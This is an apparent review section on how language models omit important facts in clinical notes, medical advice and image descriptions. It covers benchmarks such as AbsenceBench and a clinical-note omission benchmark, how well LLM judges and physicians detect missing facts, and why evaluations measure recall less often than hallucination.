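A written rubric helps language models agree on how important a clinical detail is. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a paper on automatic checks for omissions that accompanies the census, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models grade the importance of clinical details. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.18 without a rubric and 0.66 with one. The models and the details also differed between the two tests, so the rubric may not account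 for all of the improvement. Two clinicians who used the rubric on findings from the census gave the same grade as the models in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

### Omissions in medical advice

Medical advice has to state what should happen next, not just report what happened as a clinical note does. It may leave out a test, treatment or warning that the patient's condition calls for, even if nobody has mentioned it. The reference set for these omissions therefore comes from medical knowledge as well as the patient's record, and experts may disagree about what belongs in it.

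*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* measures both errors in advice on treating ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to part of the brain. It compares single language models with a system that divides the work among several model instances, called agents:

| System | Hallucination rate | Omission rate | Clinical safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
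| Single model | 33.6% | 38.5% | 3.70 |
| Several agents | 20.6% | 24.5% | 4.01 |

Omissions were slightly more common than hallucinations in both systems, and using several agents reduced both kinds of error. The safety score also rose, but we can't tell from these averages how much of the gain came from fewer omissions. Stroke treatment is a narrow and urgent field, so the rates may not apply to other kinds of advice.

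### How an omission affects an automatic controller

A doctor who reads an incomplete note may notice that something is missing and ask the patient, but a program that acts on a description may have no way to notice the gap or ask about it.

Suppose an automatic forklift uses a vision-language model to describe the warehouse aisle ahead. A second program turns the description into a list of facts, and a controller applies the rule "stop if a person is in the path". The controller treats any fact not on the list as false, a convention from databases and logic programming called the closed-world assumption. This is reasonable when the list is complete, just as a traveller can assume there is no 3:15 train if the timetable doesn't show one.

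In this version of the example, the person behind the pallet is in the forklift's path. The model produces caption A, "A forklift stands next to a pallet in front of a shelving unit", and the following happens:

1. The second program lists three facts: there is a forklift, there is a pallet and there is a shelving unit.
2. The controller looks for a person in the path and finds no such entry.
3. Under the closed-world assumption, it sets "a person is in the path" to false.
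4. The condition of the rule is not met, so the forklift drives on.

Every statement in the caption is true and the controller works as designed. The omission has nevertheless become a false belief that the path is clear. A hallucinated person has the opposite effect:

| Person in the path | Description reports a person | Controller's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stops | Correct |
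| Yes | No (omission) | Drives on | Possible collision |
| No | No | Drives on | Correct |
| No | Yes (hallucination) | Stops | Needless stop |

A needless stop by a forklift wastes time and can be dangerous if another vehicle is close behind. But it is easy to notice, because someone can see that the aisle is empty and report the fault. If the model omits a person, the error may go unnoticed until the forklift hits them, or may never be noticed if they happen to step aside.

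Such omissions would barely lower ordinary object recall. For example, a test might have 1,000 photographs of aisles, each with eight annotated objects, and show a person in the path in 20 of them. A model that names every object except five of those people would have a recall of 7,995 ÷ 8,000 = 99.9%, but its recall for people in the path would be only 15 ÷ 20 = 75%. A test for this use would have to report recall for people in the path separately and include enough photographs of them to measure it well.

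Whether an omission or a hallucination is more dangerous depends on the program's rule. A program that approves penicillin unless the record lists an allergy becomes dangerous when the note omits the allergy. An invented allergy is dangerous if the program withholds aspirin from patients with a recorded allergy, as in the chest-pain case from the census. In general, an omission makes the program follow its default, so omissions are most dangerous when the default is to go ahead.

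One remedy is to make the forklift stop by default and drive only if the description states that the path is clear. Caption A would then stop the forklift, but so would any description of an empty aisle that doesn't say it is empty. The most dangerous error becomes a hallucination, the false statement that the path is clear. This is an improvement in one respect, because a second system can check an explicit claim against the image.

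Another remedy is to let the controller treat a fact as true, false or unknown, and have it slow down or look again when the answer is unknown. This works only if the description distinguishes "nobody is there" from "I could not see". For clinical notes, the better prompt in Experiment 8 of Asgari and colleagues similarly told the model to record whether drug allergies were present or not, and to mark the status of a medical problem as unknown if the transcript did not give it. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10, although the prompt also changed in several other ways.

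## Whether automatic checkers and people notice missing facts

A reviewer, either an LLM judge or a person, could catch an omission by comparing a note with its source before a doctor or a program acts on the note. Researchers test both kinds of reviewer by deliberately removing facts from notes. LLM judges notice false or added statements far more reliably than missing ones. They do better when they first list the facts in the source and then look for each one in the note, but even then they miss most omissions. There is little evidence about people. In one study, physicians missed most of the planted omissions, but they missed other errors about as often.

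### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple version of the problem. The model receives a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and has to list the missing lines. It doesn't have to judge which lines matter, and a short program could solve the task by comparing the two texts.

The 4,302 test items average about 5,000 tokens and come from three kinds of text:

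- poems, cut to between 100 and 1,000 lines
- sequences of numbers in ascending, descending or random order
- pull requests, which are proposed changes to software, from the code-sharing site GitHub

The score is F1, because a model that copied out the whole original would have perfect recall. These are the results for 6 of the 14 models:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
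| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 38.7% | 29.5% | 23.1% | 30.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

No model scored above 40% on pull requests. Mixtral has a perfect score on needle-in-a-haystack tests of the same length, so a model's ability to find a sentence in a text is a poor predictor of whether it will notice a missing one. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may score much higher.

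Reasoning before answering raised the average F1 of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only 7.9% in relative terms, and it added about 8,000 tokens per item, more than the input contained. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were rewriting the document to find the gaps.

The same researchers also tested whether three models could find inserted lines instead of deleted ones. F1 was about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. However, the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, so they stood out in a poem or a piece of software, while nothing draws attention to a missing line. Inserting lines from elsewhere in the same poem would have been a fairer comparison. Still, the same models scored 30% to 74% on deleted lines of poetry, a gap that is probably too large to be explained entirely by the choice of inserted lines.

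Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that several missing lines in a row are easier to reproduce than scattered ones. The scoring may also explain part of the effect, since the same number of wrong guesses lowers precision more when there are few missing lines to find. A clinical note that omits one allergy resembles these harder cases because so little is missing.

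### Whether attention explains the difficulty

Fu and colleagues propose that the cause is the transformer's attention mechanism. Each token in the input supplies a "key" that attention can match. A deleted line supplies no keys, so the model has nothing to attend to where the line used to be.

They tested this by marking each gap with either "missing line" in angle brackets or ten underscores. F1 rose by an average of 35.7%, relative to its previous value, across the three models and both markers. With the "missing line" marker, F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without reasoning), from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

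This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. Markers show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would make the task easier whatever the cause of the difficulty. Claude still scored only 64.9% on pull requests with the gaps marked, so locating the gaps was only part of the problem. Markers also can't serve as a remedy, because anyone who could place them would already have found the omissions.

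### Errors in clinicians' own notes

A clinical note rewords a conversation, so a checker can't compare the two line by line. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by Fox and colleagues, tests this harder case. Its authors all work at Composo, which builds evaluation tools, and one of the judges they tested comes from the company's product.

They first considered the common method of using clinicians' notes as the reference set. A language model compared 98 notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. A discrepancy was material if it could change a reader's understanding of the patient or the treatment.

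| Collection | Notes | Material discrepancies per note |
|---|---|---|
| PriMock57 (UK primary care) | 53 | 10.7 |
| ACI-Bench (US outpatient care) | 45 | 7.1 |

Missing facts made up just over half of all discrepancies in both collections. Other notes made an uncertain statement definite. In one consultation, the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a firm diagnosis.

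The 100% figure comes from a single model applying a strict standard, and the clinicians who wrote the PriMock57 notes had not been asked for more than a brief summary. The number of discrepancies per note matters more, because if these notes were used as the reference set, their gaps and errors would carry over into the scores.

### Notes with one known error

Fox and colleagues therefore built their reference sets from the transcripts:

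1. A language model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that the note should contain, with a supporting quotation for each. Three further checks look for unsupported facts, trivial facts and information from outside the transcript.
2. A model corrects the clinician's note against this list. The result is the "clean" note.
3. A model finds every place where the clean note states a given fact.
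4. An edit removes the fact, either everywhere or only from its main position. In other pairs, the edit adds a false statement or alters a true one.
5. Models from different families check the new removals. They reject a pair if, for example, the fact is still there or the note no longer reads naturally.

The extraction step found 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed for consultations written for the study. It produced 42 required facts per consultation, compared with 24 in the lists people made, so a further step kept only those whose absence would make a note deficient.

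Removing a fact completely was difficult. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 removal attempts passed the checks.

The benchmark has 500 pairs, and the main tests used 495 of them. Of those, 293 have an edited note that lacks a fact, and 202 have one that contains an added or altered statement. There are also 112 clean notes for measuring false alarms.

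Each fact has an importance grade based on a written rubric. Models agreed much more on these grades when they used the rubric (a kappa of 0.66, against 0.18 without it). When the test with the rubric more closely matched the one without it, kappa was still 0.50 to 0.56. Without the rubric, the disagreements mostly ran in one direction. Of 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical. The rubric also made grading more severe. One family of models graded 64% of the same details as critical with it and 51% without.

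### Eight versions of an LLM judge

The eight judges all used the same GPT model with reasoning turned off, and they covered every combination of three choices. The prompt asked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. The judge answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered once, or eight times with the answers combined.

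The main measure is the share of pairs in which a judge rates the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

Four of the eight prompts never mentioned omissions, so their low scores are unsurprising. The other four are the better test:

| Judge asked about support and completeness | Pairs: added or altered | Pairs: omission | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
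|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Yes or no, eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score, once | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The last two columns are closer to real use, where a judge is given one note and no clean version to compare it with. The yes-or-no judges flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about a third of the clean ones. The judges that gave scores flagged few notes of either kind.

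Rewording the prompt helped little. The prompt for the company's own judge included the instruction that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered the share of omissions the judge caught from 16.4% to 13.1%. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share to 25.6%, with false alarms unchanged at 12.1%. An automatic prompt optimiser appeared to improve one paired score by 5.2 points, but on new consultations its rewritten prompt scored 2.3 points lower than the original.

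Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the same single-score prompt, reaching 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.68 on omissions. It flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and 2.1% of the clean ones. Under a stricter rule that flagged any score below 10, it caught 44.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the clean ones. That false-alarm rate is within the 10% limit that Fox and colleagues set for a usable checker, so their conclusion that no ordinary judge is usable applies only to the GPT model. Gemini could not run with reasoning turned off, which may account for some of its lead.

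Fox and colleagues cite an independent 2026 study of medical chatbots, by DeLucia and colleagues, that is consistent with the main result. In that study, LLM judges of completeness did no better than chance, or only slightly better.

### Listing the facts before checking the note

The question "Is anything missing?" gives a judge no particular statement to check. "Does the note state that the patient is allergic to penicillin?" does, and the judge can answer it by looking for the allergy. Fox and colleagues built a sequence of model calls, which they call a pipeline, that replaces the open question with many specific ones:

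1. A model reads the transcript without the note and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model deletes unsupported or repeated facts and grades the rest by importance. About 38 remain.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent in the note.
4. Another model looks again for any fact the judge marked as absent.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

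The last step matters because one omission barely lowers average coverage, by less than 3 points if one of 38 facts is missing. On consultations not used for prompt tuning, clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off based on average coverage caught 7.6% of these omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

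The other method used a prompt from the prompt optimiser that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check each one. This prompt did badly at first because the judge had no room to write out the list. With reasoning turned on, the judge gave nearly every clean note a score of 10, so any lower score could serve as a flag. The results below use the majority of three runs.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
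|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

At these rates, if 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the pipeline would catch 37 omissions, miss 113 and raise 23 false alarms. The single prompt would catch 55, miss 95 and raise 53 false alarms.

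### What produces the improvement

Fox and colleagues tested which part of the pipeline helps by giving an ordinary judge the pipeline's list of facts but still asking for one overall score. The judge's performance on the omission pairs rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A version of the pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79, so most of the gain came from the separate verdicts.

Reasoning helped too. It raised the ordinary judge from 0.57 to 0.67 without any list, and to 0.70 with one.

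With the same reasoning budget, the ordinary prompt and the optimised prompt both scored 0.67 on omissions, which weakens the case for the single prompt. The instruction to list facts may not have helped the judge tell the notes apart. The optimised prompt's known advantage is that it gives clean notes a perfect score, but nobody tested whether the ordinary prompt does the same on the GPT model with reasoning on.

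The pipeline's method resembles the way the benchmark was made, which could favour the pipeline. A simpler fact-checking recipe with its own prompts did about as well on the paired test, so this resemblance is less likely to explain the pipeline's results. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But that physician is one of the paper's authors and helped to design the study.

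The pipeline is also worse at detecting hallucinations. Its coverage score separated notes with added or altered facts from clean ones only 66% of the time, because a false addition leaves all the listed facts in place. Anyone using it would need a second judge to check the claims in the note.

These results seem to conflict with those of Dejl and colleagues, whose simplest detector agreed with known gaps 85% of the time. That detector's prompt asked for a list of covered and missing facts, which made it closer to the pipeline than to a judge asked an open question. The gaps were also easier to see, because each answer gave one side of a contradiction and the texts contained the other. A fact missing from a clinical note is one of several dozen, and its absence doesn't conflict with anything else in the note.

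### Facts stated elsewhere in the note

Both methods fail when a note is missing its main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged 4.

It is debatable whether they should have, since a note that still states a fact has not strictly omitted it. Without these 57 notes, the detection rate would be 30.5% for the pipeline and 44.1% for the single prompt, both still less than half.

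Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving statement is usually in the wrong place. Across the whole benchmark, it was under a different heading from the deleted one in 55 of 61 cases. But in 37 of the 61, the fact survived in the assessment and plan, which many readers would look at. Checking each section separately might catch misplaced facts, but nobody has tested this on the benchmark.

### Results on real notes

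The benchmark notes have one planted error each, while real notes often have several. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from their census of commercial scribes. In the census, 87 of these notes had a verified omission and the other 174 had no detected error.

| | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Cleared notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 85.1% | 44.2% |

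Some apparent false alarms are probably real omissions that did not meet the census's strict standard. Even so, the benchmark's rates clearly don't apply to real notes. After the researchers chose a new cut-off for the single prompt, it caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and flagged 5.2% of the cleared ones. They did not adjust the pipeline in the same way.

The pipeline flagged 45 of the notes with a verified omission. In 34 of these, the flag named the same fact as the census, although a program made that comparison by matching words.

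### How a checker decides which facts matter

A checker that lists facts also needs a way to select the ones that belong in the text. The pipeline has a language model apply a rubric. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher et al., 2024) instead lists the facts in a conversation between a patient and a clinician, finds those missing from the summary and measures how important each is to a simulated differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Schumacher et al. report broad agreement with clinical experts. This method comes closer to measuring harm than a relevance rating does, but it could undervalue a penicillin allergy, which affects the treatment and often has no bearing on the diagnosis.

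OmitEHR, the detector that Lin and colleagues developed at Stanford University, learns importance from clinicians' past summaries. It works on the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a stay:

1. GPT-5 mini compares 2.9 million sentences from the records of 5,000 hospital stays with the summaries that clinicians wrote. It labels each sentence as absent from the summary, indirectly related to it or directly included.
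2. A smaller model trains on most of these labels and learns to predict which sentences a clinician would use.
3. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks every sentence in the record.
4. A language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences. Any it doesn't cover are possible omissions.

Checking one summary this way cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on the model, which is 5.6 to 6.7 times less than asking a language model to rate every sentence.

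Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each of 25 summaries, and did the same for a version that used GPT-5 mini to rate importance:

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5 mini ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 of 250 (56.4%) | 83 of 250 (33.2%) |
| Confirmed by both | 71 of 250 (28.4%) | 17 of 250 (6.8%) |

OmitEHR did better over ten candidates, but the two methods were about equal on the single highest-ranked one. The clinicians also saw a language model's short explanation of each candidate, which may have influenced them. The study included no decoys, such as facts the summary already covered, so it can't show how often the clinicians would have confirmed a false candidate.

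These percentages measure the precision of the flags. Lin and colleagues did not measure the detector's recall, which would have required clinicians to read about 580 sentences per stay. The top 100 sentences contained only 52% of the sentences GPT-5 mini had labelled as related to the clinician's summary, so OmitEHR never checks many potentially relevant sentences. Some of these sentences repeat the same fact, so the loss is smaller than it looks.

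The model also learns clinicians' habits from past summaries. If clinicians regularly leave out a certain kind of fact, the model will rank it low and will not report its absence. The discrepancies in the 98 reference notes suggest this is a real risk, although those notes came from simulated consultations, not hospital stays.

EmbedKDECheck, which Oukelmoun and colleagues published in 2025, does not weigh facts by importance. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the method turns the source and the summary into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then uses kernel density estimation, a statistical measure of how closely points cluster, to find parts of the source that the summary does not cover. This takes little computation, but a missing greeting could count as much as a missing allergy. Lin and colleagues did not include EmbedKDECheck in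 their comparison, so their results don't show how much accuracy it loses.

### Whether people notice missing facts

The most direct evidence about people comes from a second 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite. Physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors and caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

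Fox and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two kinds of error seems specific to LLM judges and not a feature of reviewing in general. They call the comparison only indicative, because patient messages are a different task and they did not test people themselves. The result may also depend on which errors the researchers planted, since an obvious omission is easier to catch than a subtle false statement. The study does show that physician review is a weak safeguard against both kinds of error.

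Other published detection rates for people range from about 25% to 92%, depending on the task and on whether the reviewer has the source. A physician who reads only a drafted message must rely on medical knowledge to notice that something is missing, while one who also has the full record can check the message against it.

The scribe audits offer some indirect evidence that people overlook omissions when they have no list of key facts to check against. Trainee doctors who checked notes from memory found 2.9 errors per note, while reviewers with such lists found 16.4 and 23.6 in two other audits. The audits covered different scribes and consultations, so the lists may explain only part of the difference. Omissions still made up most of the errors the trainees reported.

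People also disagree about whether a missing fact matters. The two clinicians who reviewed 250 OmitEHR candidates disagreed on 70 of them, with a kappa of 0.43. When they rejected a candidate, it was usually because they thought the fact was not important enough to include.

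## Why recall is measured less often than precision

Many omissions go unnoticed because evaluators never checked for them. Reviews of medical research suggest that fewer studies measure completeness than accuracy, though a large share measure both. No review reports how many studies measure recall of safety-critical facts separately, so the claim that few do rests on individual examples.

The most convincing reason researchers give for measuring recall less often than precision is that recall requires a list of the facts an output should contain. But this doesn't explain why some image studies leave out recall even though their benchmark already supplies such a list.

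### How often researchers measure each

Three medical reviews allow a rough comparison. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) covers 30 studies of systems that summarise clinical text. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers studies in which people rated models' output in health care. *Evaluation of large language model–generated information in diabetes health patient education* covers model-generated advice for people with diabetes.

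| Subject of the review | Studies that assessed accuracy | Studies that assessed completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of clinical text | 12 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Human ratings in health care | 56 | 37 |
| Diabetes education | 62% | 24% |

The 5 in the first row includes only studies whose criterion clearly concerns missing content, such as "completeness" or "omission or insertion". Bednarczyk and colleagues use a broader category that also includes relevance and informativeness. With that category, each column has 12 studies.

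The second row comes from the studies that the review lists under each heading. Of the 56 that assessed accuracy, 32 also assessed completeness.

A completeness rating is often much cruder than a recall score. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evaluating Large Language Model Applications* (2024) reports that many medical studies measure completeness alongside correctness, but gives no count. One study it describes used a three-point scale of incomplete, adequate and comprehensive. An "incomplete" rating doesn't show which fact is missing or how important it is.

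If automatic scores count, recall does not seem to be measured less often than precision for clinical summaries, because 24 of the 30 studies used ROUGE, which began as a recall score. But ROUGE only compares words, so it can miss an omitted fact that is important. Only 7 of the 30 studies validated their reference summaries.

There is no comparable count for language research in general. Schmidtová and colleagues recorded details of 64 human evaluations, including the definition of hallucination and the number of annotators, but not whether the annotators looked for omissions. They also selected papers that evaluate hallucination, so their sample could not show how common each measure is.

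Interest in hallucination grew quickly. In one search of conferences and journals, the number of papers mentioning it rose from 36 in 2019 (2% of the total) to 748 in 2024 (24.5%). The search did not cover omission.

### Studies that count only hallucinations

*PruneHal* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that discards the parts of an image that receive the least attention from the model as it generates text. The paper tests the method on AMBER, which has four measures for descriptions. It reports the three that concern hallucination but omits Cover, the share of annotated objects that a description mentions.

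They did check for lost detail in another way, by having GPT-4V rate how detailed the descriptions were. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rating barely changed, from 6.76 to 6.73, while the share of its captions with a hallucinated object fell from 44.6% to 35.2%. A harsher version of the method lowered the rating to 6.36, so the rating reflects some losses.

However, a rating for detail does not count the objects a caption names. In Lee's tests, one preference-optimized model wrote slightly longer captions than its base model but named about one fewer object class. Measuring Cover would have shown whether the same happened here.

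Some medical research also doesn't measure omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that MEDEC, a benchmark for models that check clinical notes, contains only errors that replace correct content with incorrect content. A model could therefore get a perfect score on MEDEC even if it can't detect that a note leaves out a patient's allergy.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of documentation systems in health care, has a table with a column for hallucinations but none for omissions. The hallucination column therefore includes Kernberg and colleagues' finding that most errors in ChatGPT-4's notes were omissions.

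### Studies that count omissions too

The scribe audits by Asgari, Anderson, Fox and their colleagues are clear counterexamples, and there are others. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* counts inaccuracies, hallucinations and clinically relevant omissions separately in summaries of 100 emergency visits. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, compares each summary with the full chart and classifies failures as omissions, unsupported assertions or contradictions.

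General guidance for medical evaluations also includes completeness. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* uses a framework by Bedi and colleagues that lists comprehensiveness and factuality as separate dimensions.

HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of health conversations, includes completeness in its scoring. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) explain in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* that physicians wrote the benchmark's criteria and weighted each one. The criteria also cover accuracy, communication, awareness of context and whether the model followed instructions. Harmful content can have a negative weight.

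This design can penalize both a missing warning and a dangerous statement. But an answer that omits a warning can still get a high overall score if it earns enough points elsewhere. To assess omissions, a reader needs a separate completeness result, and preferably the result for the most serious criteria.

### Recall needs a list of facts

An evaluator measuring precision can stop after checking every claim in the output. Measuring recall requires a reference set of what the output should include, and if the question is open-ended, there is no obvious point at which that set is complete.

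Jafari and colleagues describe two attempts to get the list from the task itself. ICAT measures how many subtopics of a question an answer covers, and VeriFact uses the prompt and the answer to look for missing facts. Jafari and colleagues object that an open-ended prompt often doesn't specify everything relevant, so they retrieve outside documents.

Even with a list, it is hard to decide when an absence counts as an error. The checking recipe with the best omission signal in Fox and colleagues' tests flagged 98.7% of the notes used as clean examples when they applied its natural rule, which flags everything it finds. An evaluator therefore has to choose a cut-off as well as a list.

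The best objection is that the main image benchmarks don't have this difficulty. AMBER's annotators have listed the objects, and the program that computes the hallucination score can compute Cover from the same nouns and list. Sun and colleagues could have reported it without new annotations. CHAIR's reference lists also allow a recall score, as several later papers have shown.

For text, a list of expected facts can be much shorter than a complete one and still be useful. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* asked physicians to highlight the key events in intensive-care records. None of the three systems tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, identified more than 40% of those events. The models are old, but other researchers could reuse the same list to test newer ones. For a few kinds of data, such as the racing data that Santillana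 used, a program can produce the list.

The need for a list of what the output should include is therefore a good explanation of why recall is measured less often for long answers and open questions, but it doesn't explain the gap well for tasks where such a list already exists.

### People disagree about which facts matter

A recall score depends on someone's judgement of what the output should include. Two clinicians reviewed possible omissions for Lin and colleagues and disagreed on more than a quarter of them. Researchers might reasonably hesitate to publish a score that would change with a different reviewer.

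But the same clinicians agreed that almost every summary lacked something important. For 24 of the 25 summaries, both confirmed at least one of the ten omissions that the detector ranked highest. Their disagreement makes the exact number of omissions uncertain but hardly affects the finding that the summaries were incomplete.

People also disagree when judging precision, as the split votes in the competition by Mickus and colleagues show. Researchers still measure hallucination, so disagreement alone can't explain why they measure recall less often.

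A rubric can set in advance how much each item matters in a particular case. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios with 184 weighted criteria. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the highest-weighted criteria, which were essential for safety.

Five deliberately difficult scenarios cannot give a general failure rate, and critical criteria may be harder to meet as well as more important. Still, an unweighted score would have hidden most of the problem.

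Jiang and colleagues recommend a safety cap, which limits the total score when an answer fails a critical criterion. For example, an answer that omits an urgent referral might score at most 40 out of 100. Clinicians still have to agree on which criteria are critical, but they don't have to rank every minor fact.

### Captions and summaries are selective

Rohrbach and colleagues, who introduced CHAIR, argued that captions are summaries and that people do not generally expect them to mention every object. A caption may be better for leaving out a distant chair. Under this view, low recall is normal in captioning.

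Clinical notes are also selective. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, contrasts transcription, which must reproduce what people said, with writing the clinical record, which requires judgement about what to leave out.

The argument justifies leaving some facts out of the reference set, but not doing without a reference set. Rohrbach and colleagues themselves call missing salient objects a failure, and a score such as the Pyramid method's can allow for outputs that select what to include.

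The task has also changed since 2018. The captions that Rohrbach and colleagues studied were usually one short sentence. Sun and colleagues, following two earlier papers, compute CHAIR on answers to the prompt "Please describe this image in detail". A user who asks for detail wants more than a summary, so the original reason for ignoring omissions is now weaker.

Without a recall measure, an evaluator can't distinguish good selection from careless omission. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study in which AI scribes were associated with shorter notes. The review points out that these notes could have been more efficient or could have left out relevant facts.

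### Whether users mind false statements more

It makes sense to measure hallucination first if users object more to false statements than to missing ones. As evidence that they do, Rohrbach and colleagues cite a competition for describing film clips, in which human judges cared more about correctness than specificity, and a 2017 study by MacLeod and colleagues of how visually impaired people react to automatic captions.

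The second study gives only partial support. Rohrbach and colleagues report that some of its participants preferred correctness and others coverage. They conclude that hallucination is an obvious concern for the many who value correctness. That is reasonable, but by the same argument omission is a concern for those who value coverage, so a benchmark that reports only hallucination serves just one of these groups.

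A preference about captions in general may also not apply to information about danger. Someone who prefers a short, reliable caption for a friend's holiday photograph could still want to know about a possible car in the road ahead. As Rohrbach and colleagues describe the two studies, neither asked people to weigh errors by the harm they could cause.

A film judge who has watched the clip can notice both omissions and false statements, but a blind person who reads a caption often has no independent way to check for either. Their preference may come from the errors that someone else later points out, which are more likely to be false statements because a person can quote those.

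### Missing facts are hard to notice

A false statement appears in the output, where a reader can question it. A missing fact leaves a text that may read perfectly well.

Some error measures can miss omissions. *Trial Files*, a project that uses a language model to summarise clinical trials, checks seven features of each trial for hallucinations, including the number of participants and the main outcome. If the summary lacks a feature, the reviewer can mark it "NA" instead of recording a hallucination. An omission therefore may not appear in the hallucination result, but it does lower the project's separate accuracy score, which requires each feature to be both present and correct.

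It is unclear whether human readers miss omissions more often than other errors. In the second study by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught roughly the same share of planted omissions as of other planted errors, and missed most of both. A false allergy in a fluent note can be just as hard to notice as a missing one if the reader doesn't have the source.

Researchers usually have the source, so they can check the output for omissions. The difficulty of noticing omissions is therefore probably a better explanation of why users rarely report them than of why researchers don't count them.

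Automatic evaluation could make the gap harder to close. Schmidtová and colleagues found that the share of hallucination papers that mention human evaluation fell from 57% in 2023 to 44% in 2024, while the number that used LLM judges rose from 1 to 40. Ordinary LLM judges detect added content much better than missing content, so studies that rely on them are likely to find more additions than omissions, even if their prompts mention both.

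### Benchmarks that reward saying less or guessing

Researchers can easily compare a new method with earlier ones by reporting a well-known hallucination score. If that score doesn't include recall, they have little to gain from reporting recall separately. The AMBER Score leaves out Cover, the benchmark's measure of recall, and CHAIR-DPO trains a model directly on CHAIR, which doesn't count omissions.

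Fazli and colleagues argue that such benchmarks overestimate progress by rewarding cautious output. They also say that most studies of methods for reducing hallucination report mainly hallucination rates. They give no count to support this, but PruneHal is one such study.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) seems to argue the opposite. Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly. A guess earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns 0, so the model scores higher on average by guessing. Developers who train for high scores on these benchmarks will therefore get models that confidently state false things.

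Both arguments can be right because they concern different kinds of tests:

| Scoring rule | Correct statement | False statement | No statement | Best strategy for a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions | 1 point | 0 points | 0 points | Always guess |
| Hallucination rate in descriptions | Lowers the rate | Raises the rate | No effect | State only what is nearly certain |
| Accuracy with a penalty for errors | 1 point | Loses points | 0 points | Answer when confident enough |

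Accuracy over all questions is a form of recall, because each question has a required answer and an abstention counts as a miss. The claim that researchers neglect recall therefore applies to descriptions, summaries and long answers, where no one has asked for each fact separately, but not to short factual questions.

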